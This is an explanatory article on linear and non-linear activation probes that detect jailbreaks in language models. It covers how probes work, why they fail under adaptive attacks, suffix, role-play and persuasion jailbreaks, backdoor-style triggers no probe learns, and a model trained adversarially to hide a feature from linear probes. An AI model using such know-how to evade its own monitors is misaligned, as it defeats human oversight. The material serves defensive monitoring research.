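# Linear and non-linear probes for detecting jailbreaks from a language model's activations

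## How activation probes work and why most are linear

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Developers train probes to detect a property of the text or of the model's state, such as whether a user has asked for something harmful. Probes are often used to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The probe runs alongside the model without changing it and returns a score. The developer decides whether a high score blocks the answer, creates a log entry, or triggers a slower and more careful check.

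Most probes are linear, meaning their score is a weighted sum of the model's activations plus a constant. A non-linear probe also responds to interactions between activations, so it can draw boundaries that a linear probe cannot.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

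Each layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update as:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network inside each layer) transforms the vector at each token separately. The residual stream at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

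Attention lets the activation at a late token carry information about the whole prompt before it. No single entry of the residual stream has a built-in meaning, so a feature such as "the request is harmful" can lie along any direction in the space. A probe therefore has to weigh all 4,096 entries together.

### Training a linear probe

Training a probe starts with labelled prompts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 86,800 training texts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them adversarially written. The developer runs each text through the model and stores the activations from a chosen layer, then trains the probe on those activations without running the model again.

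The choice of layer is a matter of trial. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes across the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. (Their probes look for conversations in which an answer could do substantial harm, a wider target than jailbreaks.)

The usual fitting method is logistic regression. It gives each text a probability

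p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products, b is a constant, and sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose an activation has three entries instead of 4,096, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. The products of the entries and weights are 2, −0.5 and −1, which sum to 0.5. Adding b gives a score of 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. If the prompt was harmful, its label is 1, so the probability is about 0.27 too low. With a step size of 1, training adds 0.27 times h to the weights and 0.27 to b. The weights become roughly (1.54, 0.23, −1.87), b becomes 0.77, and the same prompt now gets a probability of about 0.94. Logistic regression repeats these corrections over all the texts until the total error stops falling.

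A threshold turns the probability into a decision. The activations that score exactly at the threshold form a flat surface perpendicular to w, and the probe flags everything on one side of it. Raising the threshold moves the surface along w without tilting or bending it.

An MLP probe puts a layer of hidden units between the activation and the score:

p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

Each row of W defines one hidden unit, which computes its own weighted sum of the activation's entries. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and v weights the results. Without the ReLU, the expression would reduce to a linear probe. The ReLU lets an entry of the activation affect the output strongly in some texts and not at all in others.

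For a 4,096-dimensional activation, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters: 4,096 weights and one constant. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has 1,049,089, about 256 times as many, made up of 1,048,576 weights in W, 256 constants in c, 256 weights in v and one final constant. An MLP probe with ten hidden units has 40,981 parameters.

### From tokens to a whole text

A prompt of 300 tokens yields 300 activations at each layer, and the developer needs one verdict. Aggregation is the rule that gets there.

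- Last-token aggregation scores only the final token and relies on attention to have gathered the relevant information there.
- Mean aggregation averages the scores over all tokens, which suits properties that depend on the whole text but can dilute a short harmful passage in a long harmless one.
- Maximum aggregation keeps the highest token score, which suits short passages but lets one misleading word decide.

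McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging over tokens worked clearly better than using the last token for their target. Taking the maximum was competitive on one medical dataset, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the answer. More complex rules use learned token weights or average over a moving window.

A probe described as linear may be linear only at each token, depending on how it combines token scores into one score for the whole text. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a linear probe that averages is linear over the whole text, but one that takes the maximum is not. Suppose text A has two tokens with scores 3 and −1, and text B has two with scores −1 and 3. Both have a maximum of 3, so a threshold of 2 flags both. A text whose activations lie exactly halfway between those of A and B has token scores of 1 and 1,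 so its maximum is 1 and it is not flagged. No flat boundary can produce this result, because if A and B are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every point between them.

### What the detector predicts

"Jailbreak detector" can mean at least four things, depending on the labels. A developer may train a probe to recognise a harmful request, the presence of an attack (the role-play, encoding or other disguise), a coming refusal, or an attack that succeeds. The labels come apart easily:

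| Prompt and response | Harmful request | Attack present | Refusal | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for bomb instructions; the model refuses | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same request inside a role-play; the model refuses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Same role-play; the model gives vague generalities | yes | yes | no | no |
| Same role-play; the model gives usable instructions | yes | yes | no | yes |
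| Role-play that asks for a bread recipe; the model gives it | no | yes | no | no |

Test sets differ in which of these columns they measure. WildJailbreak's evaluation split, which *CT0* (2026) uses to test a security classifier, has 2,000 harmful and 210 benign requests, all in adversarial wording. A detector of attack style would flag all 2,210, so only a detector of harm can do well on this split.

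Identifying the jailbreak techniques in a conversation is itself hard. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) gave GPT-5 conversations without the final reply and asked it to list the techniques used. GPT-5 found 22% of them on average at the coarsest level of the taxonomy, and 26% when the prompt included the taxonomy.

Refusal labels have a different problem. They come from the model's own behaviour, and the model does not refuse when a jailbreak works, so a probe that only predicts refusal will tend to miss successful jailbreaks. Labelling a jailbreak as successful also requires judging the answer. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates refusals from irrelevant answers and counts an attack as successful only when the answer is relevant and gives detailed, accurate guidance. A probe run only on the prompt has to predict whether the answer will meet these criteria, while one run on the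 answer's tokens can detect signs of this directly.

A probe can also learn something other than what its training labels are meant to capture. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) evaluated two probes on the same model using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The probe on an early layer scored only 0.643 at separating harmful from benign prompts but 0.866 at separating two harmless collections of text, so it largely detected topic. The probe on a middle layer detected harm with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts produced by an adaptive attack.

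### The case for linear probes

The theoretical argument is the linear representation hypothesis: models represent features as directions in activation space. In its strong form, an activation is approximately a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

in which each φ is the direction of one feature and each α says how strongly that feature is present. If harmfulness has such a direction, a probe whose weights line up with it can read off the strength with a single weighted sum, apart from some interference where other features' directions overlap with it.

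*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the term to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 and distinguishes the strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from the weak one (some are). The strong version looks false, because language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version has a lot of support, and the survey lists refusal, deception and harmful behaviour among the features that researchers have found along linear directions. A linear monitor requires only that the feature it detects is a direction.

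Theory gives some reason to expect directions to appear. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that learning to predict the next token produces them. Lee and colleagues caution that the best-known proofs of this kind apply only to the last layer. Probes often read the middle layers, where the evidence for such directions is purely empirical.

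The same survey describes a feature that seemed non-linear until researchers changed the probe's labels. They trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabeled the stones as "mine" (those of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's), accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. A linear probe that fails on jailbreaks might likewise have the wrong label, so its failure alone doesn't show that the feature is non-linear.

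Saving compute is a good reason to prefer probes to a second language model, but a weak reason to prefer a linear probe to a small MLP. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe takes about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token, and an MLP probe with 256 hidden units takes about 2.1 million. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the model itself takes about 16 billion per token, so even the MLP probe adds only about 0.013% to the computation.

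The better argument for linear probes is that labelled jailbreaks are scarce and new kinds keep appearing. A probe with a million parameters can memorise a few thousand examples without learning anything that generalises. McKenzie and colleagues saw a mild version of this among their own probes. Mean aggregation did best on small training sets, and the variants that weight tokens unequally needed more data before they outperformed it. But linear probes can overfit too. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, so a linear probe trained on 1,000 prompts can score perfectly on them even if the labels are random. It needs regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a test on fresh data as much as an MLP does.

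Finally, a linear probe is easy to inspect. Its weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, so a developer can score each token separately to see which ones raised the total, or compare the probe's direction with that of another feature. An MLP probe is harder to inspect because the effect of each activation entry on the score depends on which hidden units are active, and this varies from text to text.

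### What a more complex probe proves

Interpretability researchers also use linear probes because they want a probe's success at finding a property in the activations to be evidence about the model. The more computation the probe can do itself, the weaker that evidence is.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy exceeds what it could reach by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with its part of speech. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well on the control task only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

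| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task and more than twenty points higher on memorisation. It often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate markers of plurality and proper nouns into the wrong label. On the harder task of linking words in a sentence's grammatical tree, the MLP scored 92.3 against the simpler probe's 89.0, and MLPs stayed ahead after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the syntactic information.

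*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks because ranking its probes by selectivity contradicted its other evidence, and it disputes the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. Extra probe capacity sometimes makes little or no difference. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small models trained on formal tasks, an MLP probe scored 0.969 and a linear probe scored 0.961. On another set of models, the MLP recovered nothing more than the linear probe. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and treating a property that only an MLP can find as unproven until other tests confirm it.

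Most of this objection doesn't apply to a jailbreak monitor. To a developer who wants to stop harmful answers, it makes no difference whether the model represents harmfulness or the probe works it out from other features. Barez and colleagues make the same exception for detection, where the aim is to find out whether the information is present, not how the model uses it. The remaining concern is overfitting. A probe that has memorised the vocabulary of its training attacks will fail under distribution shift, when prompts differ from those in its training data. A developer can test for this by holding out whole families of attacks during training, and the MLP probe's extra parameters are justified if it beats the linear probe on those attacks.

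### False alarms when attacks are rare

A probe has to be tested under the conditions in which it will be used, where nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, and a probe catches 90% of the jailbreaks but also flags 1% of benign prompts (a 1% false positive rate). It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000), so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and the detection rate stays the same, there are 999 false alarms, and 47% of all alarms are real. The base rate, which is the share of traffic that is attacks, matters just as much. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that when attacks make up 1% of traffic, with 90% caught and a 1% false positive rate, about 48% of alarms are real.

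AUROC does not reflect any of this because it does not depend on how rare attacks are. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, yet the best caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) evaluates its detectors at false positive rates as low as 0.1%, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends reporting the detection rate for each family of attacks at a strict limit on false positives.

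The kind of benign text also affects what share of a detector's alarms are real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector at an attack rate of 2%. Its alarms were real 11.7% of the time with ordinary benign cases and 3.9% of the time with only hard negatives, which are benign cases that closely resemble attacks. Thresholds transfer poorly between datasets for the same reason. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* flagged 1.8% of the texts in its calibration set and, at the same threshold, 26% of the benign prompts in a benchmark.

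A developer can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but more attacks then get through. The fast classifier in *CT0* caught 95.5% of harmful requests and flagged 16.2% of benign ones; with a stricter threshold, it caught 88.9% and flagged 6.7%. In a linear probe, raising the threshold moves the flat decision boundary along w. Catching more attacks at the same false positive rate requires a better direction or a curved boundary.

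## Which combinations of features a linear probe can and cannot separate

A curved boundary helps only if jailbreaks lie in a region of activation space that a flat boundary cannot cut off cleanly. One argument holds that they must, because a jailbreak succeeds through a combination of features. In premises:

1. A successful jailbreak is a conjunction, a condition that holds only when two things are true together: the request is harmful, and the model does not refuse it.
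2. The model represents harmfulness and refusal along separate directions.
3. A linear probe reads one direction, so it cannot compute a conjunction.

If all of this is right, detecting successful jailbreaks takes a non-linear probe.

The numbered form is a reconstruction of looser published statements. Oldfield and colleagues come closest to it. They cite growing evidence that some features lack a simple linear structure, infer that robust monitors need something more powerful than a linear probe, and propose a probe that multiplies activation entries together. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) compares a linear probe with a model of pairwise interactions and suggests that the features behind refusal interact non-linearly. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs* concludes from a study of 35 attack methods that universal or linear features alone cannot fully explain jailbreaks.

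The first premise holds only for detectors meant to catch successful attacks, because those need the conjunction. A developer who wants to flag every harmful request, refused or not, needs only the harmfulness feature.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

The best evidence for two directions comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. A chat model's template puts a few special tokens between the user's last word and the answer. When they deleted those tokens, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the instruction has ended.

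They then compared the activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the template. At each position and layer, they computed one average over harmful instructions the model refused and another over harmless instructions it accepted. The informative cases were the model's mistakes: harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. The activations for these mistakes mostly lay nearer the average that matched the instruction's harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but nearer the average that matched the model's behaviour at the end of the template.

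Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. On Llama 2, the harmfulness direction (from the end of the instruction) and the refusal direction (from the end of the template) had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. For comparison, activations of refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and activations of accepted instructions had an average of −0.14.

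A low cosine similarity between directions from two different tokens could be due to the tokens' positions alone, so Zhao and colleagues also tested what each direction does. Adding either one to Llama 3's activations made the model refuse harmless instructions, in up to 94% of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. To distinguish their effects, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction moved the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", as expected if the refusal direction represents the act of declining and not the judgement that the instruction is harmful. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) cites this result as a reason to keep the two directions distinct.

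Optimised nonsense suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high, which is the pattern the argument relies on. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself. A detector that looks for "harmful and not refused" would miss those prompts, however well it combined the two features.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that ignores refusal. At each layer, it compares an activation with the average activation for 100 harmful examples and the average for 100 harmless ones, then it averages the results over all layers. This is a weighted sum, except that each activation is divided by its length. The table gives the percentages of successful jailbreaks and of wrongly refused harmless instructions that Latent Guard classified correctly.

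| Model | Suffix attacks | Persuasion | Templates | Refused harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 |

A nearly linear detector of one feature caught most successful suffix attacks without combining it with any other feature. It did much worse on persuasion attacks, where the harmfulness signal is weaker.

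A probe that reads only the final token may receive a weak harmfulness signal, and even a non-linear probe cannot recover information that is missing from its input. A developer can avoid this problem by concatenating the activations from the two token positions into one vector. The harmfulness direction then lies in the first half of the vector and the refusal direction in the second, so the two directions are exactly perpendicular.

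### A weighted sum can compute "and"

The premise that fails is the claim that a linear probe cannot compute a conjunction. Let A and B be two features that are either present (1) or absent (0), each on its own unit-length direction, with a right angle between the directions. A probe that gives both directions a weight of 1 produces these scores:

| A | B | Score A + B | Both present? |
|---|---|---|---|
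| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

A threshold of 1.5 separates the last row from the others. The probe uses a single direction, which can run diagonally between two features. To detect "harmful and not refused", the probe gives refusal a weight of −1. A harmful request that the model answers then scores 1, every other combination scores 0 or −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The two feature directions don't have to be at right angles. As long as neither is a multiple of the other, some weighted sum gives the same four scores.

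Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, makes the same observation on the way to a different question: a model that represents two features linearly gets "and" and "or" for free. (XOR is short for exclusive-or, which means one or the other but not both.)

A linear probe separates the conjunction of A and B with a smaller margin than A alone. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. A probe for A alone puts its boundary halfway between 0 and 1, so its margin is 0.5. For the conjunction, the boundary is the line A + B = 1.5, and the nearest points, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), are each 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, from it.

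Real activations are noisy, and a smaller margin means more errors. Suppose the measured strength of each feature varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. A prompt with only one feature has an expected score of 1, so the probe flags it by mistake when the noise exceeds 0.5. This threshold is 1.77 standard deviations, and the noise exceeds it 3.9% of the time. By symmetry, the probe also misses 3.9% of prompts that have both features.

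A non-linear rule can check each feature against its own threshold and flag a prompt only if both exceed 0.5. It wrongly flags a prompt with one feature if the absent feature rises by more than 2.5 standard deviations (a 0.6% chance) while the present one stays above 0.5 (a 99.4% chance). It misses a prompt with both features if either falls below 0.5, which happens 1.2% of the time.

| Rule | Flags prompts with one feature | Misses prompts with both |
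|---|---|---|
| A + B above 1.5 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| A + B above 1.71 | 0.6% | 15% |
| A above 0.5 and B above 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The middle row applies to a developer who must keep false alarms low. At the same false alarm rate on one-feature prompts, the linear probe misses about twelve times as many conjunctions as the non-linear probe, because its boundary is flat.

How much this matters depends on the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the linear probe makes errors on only 0.02% of either kind of prompt, so a non-linear probe can improve on it by almost nothing. Longer conjunctions are harder for a linear probe. With four features and a threshold of 3.5, the margin falls to 0.25, and noise of 0.2 per direction makes the probe flag 10.6% of prompts that have three of the four features. A non-linear probe may well beat a linear one on a conjunction, but the size of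 the gain has to be measured.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests a real conjunction in models that take an image and a request together. Asking how to serve a dish is harmful if the photograph shows spoiled food but harmless if the food is fresh, and asking for a description of the dish is harmless either way. Each group of four cases crosses a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to observe and a request to act. Only the hazardous scene with the request to act is unsafe, and a probe succeeds on a group if it gives that case the highest score. A probe given only the image scores both hazardous cases the same, so it can do no better than 0.5.

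Linear probes at intermediate layers succeeded on 0.958 of the groups with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.930 with SmolVLM2-2.2B. Zhang and colleagues then encoded the image and the text separately and joined the two vectors, so the model could not combine the two inputs. Linear probes on the joined vectors still reached 0.930 and 0.859. Simple addition would give a result like this. If a hazardous scene adds 1 and a request to act adds 1, the unsafe case scores 2 and the others score 1 or 0.

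However, ranking four related cases is easier than finding one threshold that works for all traffic. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.48, which is no better than guessing, to 0.67.

Their design also shows how a detector of one feature can be mistaken for a detector of two. A rule based only on the scene gives the unsafe case a higher score than two of the three safe cases and the same score as the third, for an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Removing one shortcut can also create another. Zhang and colleagues paired harmful and benign requests from an existing benchmark with identical photographs, so that the image alone could not give the answer. A probe given a blank grey image in place of the photograph still reached 0.9645, because the wording was enough to tell the requests apart. A test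 of whether a probe computes a conjunction has to include all four combinations of the two features.

### Combinations that no flat boundary separates

Some combinations do lie beyond every linear probe, and a short fact about weighted sums proves it. Let s(x) = w·x + b be any linear score. If the points p and q have the same sum as the points r and t, then

s(p) + s(q) = w·(p + q) + 2b = w·(r + t) + 2b = s(r) + s(t)

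A linear probe cannot flag p and q but neither r nor t. If it did, the left side would be more than twice the threshold and the right side would be at most twice the threshold, but the two sides are equal.

Exclusive-or is the smallest case that a linear probe cannot separate. It holds when exactly one of two features is present, so a probe would have to flag (1,0) and (0,1) but not (0,0) or (1,1). Both pairs sum to (1,1), so a linear probe's scores for each pair have the same total, and it cannot put both scores from one pair above its threshold and both from the other below. The best possible linear probe gets three of the four combinations right. A monitor could face this problem if its developer wanted it to flag both harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses, because in each case exactly one of "harmful" and "refused" is true.

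One product term repairs it. The score

A + B − 2AB

is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), so a threshold of 0.5 works.

The condition "(A and B) or (C and D)" is a more likely shape for a detector of harmful requests. Suppose A means that the user asks how to make something, B that the text mentions a nerve agent, C that the user asks for an address, and D that the text names a private person. A with B is dangerous, and so is C with D. But A with C may be a question about making soap and where to buy the ingredients, and B with D may be a question about a news story on a poisoning. The probe has to flag the first two combinations and pass the other two, and the sums are equal:

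(1,1,0,0) + (0,0,1,1) = (1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1)

A single linear probe can detect "A and B" or detect "C and D", but it can't detect whether at least one of the two pairs is present. The score AB + CD with a threshold of 0.5 classifies every case correctly. Two linear probes, one for each kind of harm, also classify every case correctly if either can raise the alarm, but combining them this way makes the detector non-linear.

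Even when a linear probe can't avoid some error, the error may be small. Four features have sixteen possible combinations, and a linear probe with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5.5 classifies fifteen of them correctly. It misses only the combination that has C and D but neither A nor B. The probe is nearly perfect if that combination is rare, but it misses many attacks if attackers use that combination often.

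Variety among attacks is also not enough to create this problem. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, and *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs* reports that different jailbreaks rely on distinct internal mechanisms. If each category or mechanism has its own feature, the detector needs only an "or", which it can compute by summing the features and applying a threshold of 0.5. The problem arises when each kind of attack needs its own pair of features.

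A conjunction can also defeat a linear probe if features vary in strength. Suppose the probe should flag an input only when features A and B both have a strength of at least 1. It must then flag (1,1) but not (2,0) or (0,2). Because (1,1) is the midpoint of the other two points, its score is the average of theirs, so a probe that flags (1,1) must also flag at least one of them. The separation therefore fails if both features can reach twice the required minimum. If A has no upper limit, any positive weight on A makes the probe flag (a,0) once a is large enough. An elaborate but innocent role-play could then score as high as a mildly harmful request in a mild disguise.

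A commenter on Marks's post described a case where feature strengths never exceed 1 and a feature counts as present above 0.5. The points (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) each have one feature, but their midpoint (0.7, 0.7) has both. Marks conceded that his claim about "and" fails in this case, which he called somewhat pathological. He suggested that the claim needs strengths to cluster around a typical value for each combination of features.

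A product term does not fully solve this problem, since strengths of 10 and 0.1 have the same product as 1 and 1. The detector needs to cap each feature so that extra strength no longer counts:

min(A, 1) + min(B, 1) > 1.5

An MLP probe can do this with four hidden units, because min(A, 1) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − 1) for any strength A ≥ 0.

In a real probe, A and B are weighted sums of the entries of the activation h, so we can write A = u·h and B = v·h. Their product AB is a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries. A polynomial probe of degree two adds these products to a linear probe.

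### Why a perfect fit to the training set means little

These proofs concern features, but a probe is trained on prompts, which also differ from one another in thousands of ways unrelated to harm. A linear probe can use those differences to fit the training labels without learning to predict the labels of new prompts.

Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out in 1965 how often this is possible. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three on a line. Of the 2^N ways to label them with two classes, the number that a flat boundary can separate is

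2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Up to N = d + 1 this equals 2^N, which is why a linear probe on 4,096 entries can fit any labelling of 4,097 prompts. At N = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 prompts, exactly half of the labellings are separable. The change is abrupt in high dimensions: nearly every labelling of 7,500 points is separable, and almost none of 9,000.

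A linear probe can score 100% on 4,000 training prompts labelled by an exclusive-or, provided their activations are in general position. On new prompts it would score roughly at chance, because the differences it used do not recur. A developer who saw only the training score would wrongly conclude that the combination was linearly separable.

Non-linear probes have the same weakness, and their greater capacity can make it worse. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a model's bad behaviour depends on a trigger that approximates a pseudorandom function (one whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones). An MLP probe can represent the function but cannot learn it from any feasible number of examples, so it can memorise the training set perfectly and still do no better than guessing on unseen inputs.

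According to the same paper, non-linear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler. An exclusive-or of two clearly represented features is far from pseudorandom, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an MLP to fail on it. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP therefore requires held-out data, where memorising the training examples helps neither probe.

### When the model has already combined the features

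The proof about exclusive-or assumes that the probe sees A and B and nothing else. But a language model has non-linear layers of its own. If one of them computes the product AB and writes it along a third direction, the four combinations become

(0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1)

The four points (A, B, P), where P is the product of A and B, are the corners of a tetrahedron, so a flat boundary can divide them in any way. A linear probe can compute exclusive-or with the score A + B − 2P because the model has already computed the product.

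Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had suggested that models often make the exclusive-or of two features readable by a linear probe, even when they have no obvious reason to combine the features. Marks found the idea absurd and ran an experiment to refute it. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The exclusive-or of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" has no apparent use in predicting text, but a linear probe on the middle layers of Llama-2-13B identified it almost perfectly on held-out statements. A probe that computed "or" instead would get 75%. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, a probe could still read the name and the negation but not the exclusive-or, so the exclusive-or had to come from the trained weights.

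The replies qualify the result. One commenter, using a different model and product reviews, read both features with more than 90% accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. Another reported that accuracy on the exclusive-or in Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

Commenters also proposed explanations that don't require the combination to be useful to the model. When A and B compete for the same attention heads, the model represents A slightly differently if B is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Fabien Roger passed artificial features through small random networks and found that a probe could read their exclusive-or when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one.

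A language model cannot make the exclusive-or of every subset of its features linearly readable. A commenter proved that doing so for n features takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. An activation with 4,096 entries therefore has room for at most 24 features, and a language model surely represents far more than that.

A linear probe for jailbreaks can read "harmful and not refused" with a full margin if the model represents that combination along its own direction. But combined features can also make a probe for a simple feature less reliable. Suppose a developer trains a probe for harmfulness (A) on prompts that never contain role-play (B). On those prompts, A and "A exclusive-or B" always have the same value, so the training data gives no basis for the probe to read one rather than the other.

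If a model's activations encode both whether a prompt is harmful and the exclusive-or of harm and role-play, a linear probe trained only on prompts without role-play can fail on prompts with it. The two features always agree in the training data, so the probe may give both a weight of 1. With each feature written as +1 when true and −1 when false, harmful prompts without role-play score 2 and harmless ones −2. Role-play reverses the exclusive-or, so every prompt with role-play scores 0 and the probe can no longer separate harmful from harmless prompts. This happens even though role-play never varied in the training data and so could not have correlated with harm.

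Linear probes rarely collapse like that, probably because models represent basic features more strongly than combinations of them, as Marks and Shah discussed. In Marks's data, the name and the negation each dominated one of the three directions along which the activations varied most, while the exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth direction onwards. If the exclusive-or is half as strong as A, a probe that weights each in proportion to its strength scores a harmful prompt 1.25 without role-play and 0.75 with it. Role-play reduces the margin, but the probe still classifies the prompt correctly. Marks's probes for truth behaved similarly, transferring well from Alice's statements to Bob's but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

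### A planted feature that only a non-linear probe finds

A model can also store a single, uncombined feature in a way that a linear probe cannot read. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published a small classifier as a puzzle for interpretability students. It reports whether a short text has each of eight properties, such as being a question or mentioning a food, a colour or a country. Seven of the properties have linear directions in one of the classifier's hidden layers, which has 64 entries. The challenge was to find the eighth and work out how the model stores it.

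A solver trained a linear probe and an MLP probe for each property and compared their AUROC. Both probes scored at least 0.995 on seven properties. On "mentions a country", the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than guessing, while the MLP scored 0.987. The activations still contained this information, since the classifier's own output was more than 95% accurate.

"Country" was not a combination of other properties. The solver compared it with the "and", "or" and exclusive-or of pairs of the other features, and none matched it more than 51.2% of the time. A probe with squared and product terms gave the answer, reaching 0.973. Nearly all of its success came from one axis, which had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for "food".

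The model was using the food axis twice. The sign of an activation's position along it shows whether the text mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. As a simplified picture, the four kinds of text sit at these positions:

| Text | Position on the food axis | Square of the position |
|---|---|---|
| No food, no country | −2 | 4 |
| No food, country | −1 | 1 |
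| Food, country | 1 | 1 |
| Food, no country | 2 | 4 |

Texts that mention a country lie between those that don't, so no single threshold isolates them. The AUC is 0.5 because the country texts, at −1 and 1, both score higher than the text at −2 but lower than the one at 2. They therefore score higher in two of the four comparisons that AUC counts. After the position is squared, a single threshold separates the two groups. In the actual model, the square of the position on the food axis predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

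Correlation between the two features doesn't explain the arrangement either, because the test texts contained the four combinations in nearly equal numbers.

The solver then deliberately trained new models to hide the feature. It trained a small linear classifier to predict "country" from the activations, and trained the rest of the network to make that classifier fail while keeping the network's own answers correct. In one of these models, a linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.519 and an MLP probe had an AUC of 0.974, while accuracy on all eight features stayed at about 95% or higher.

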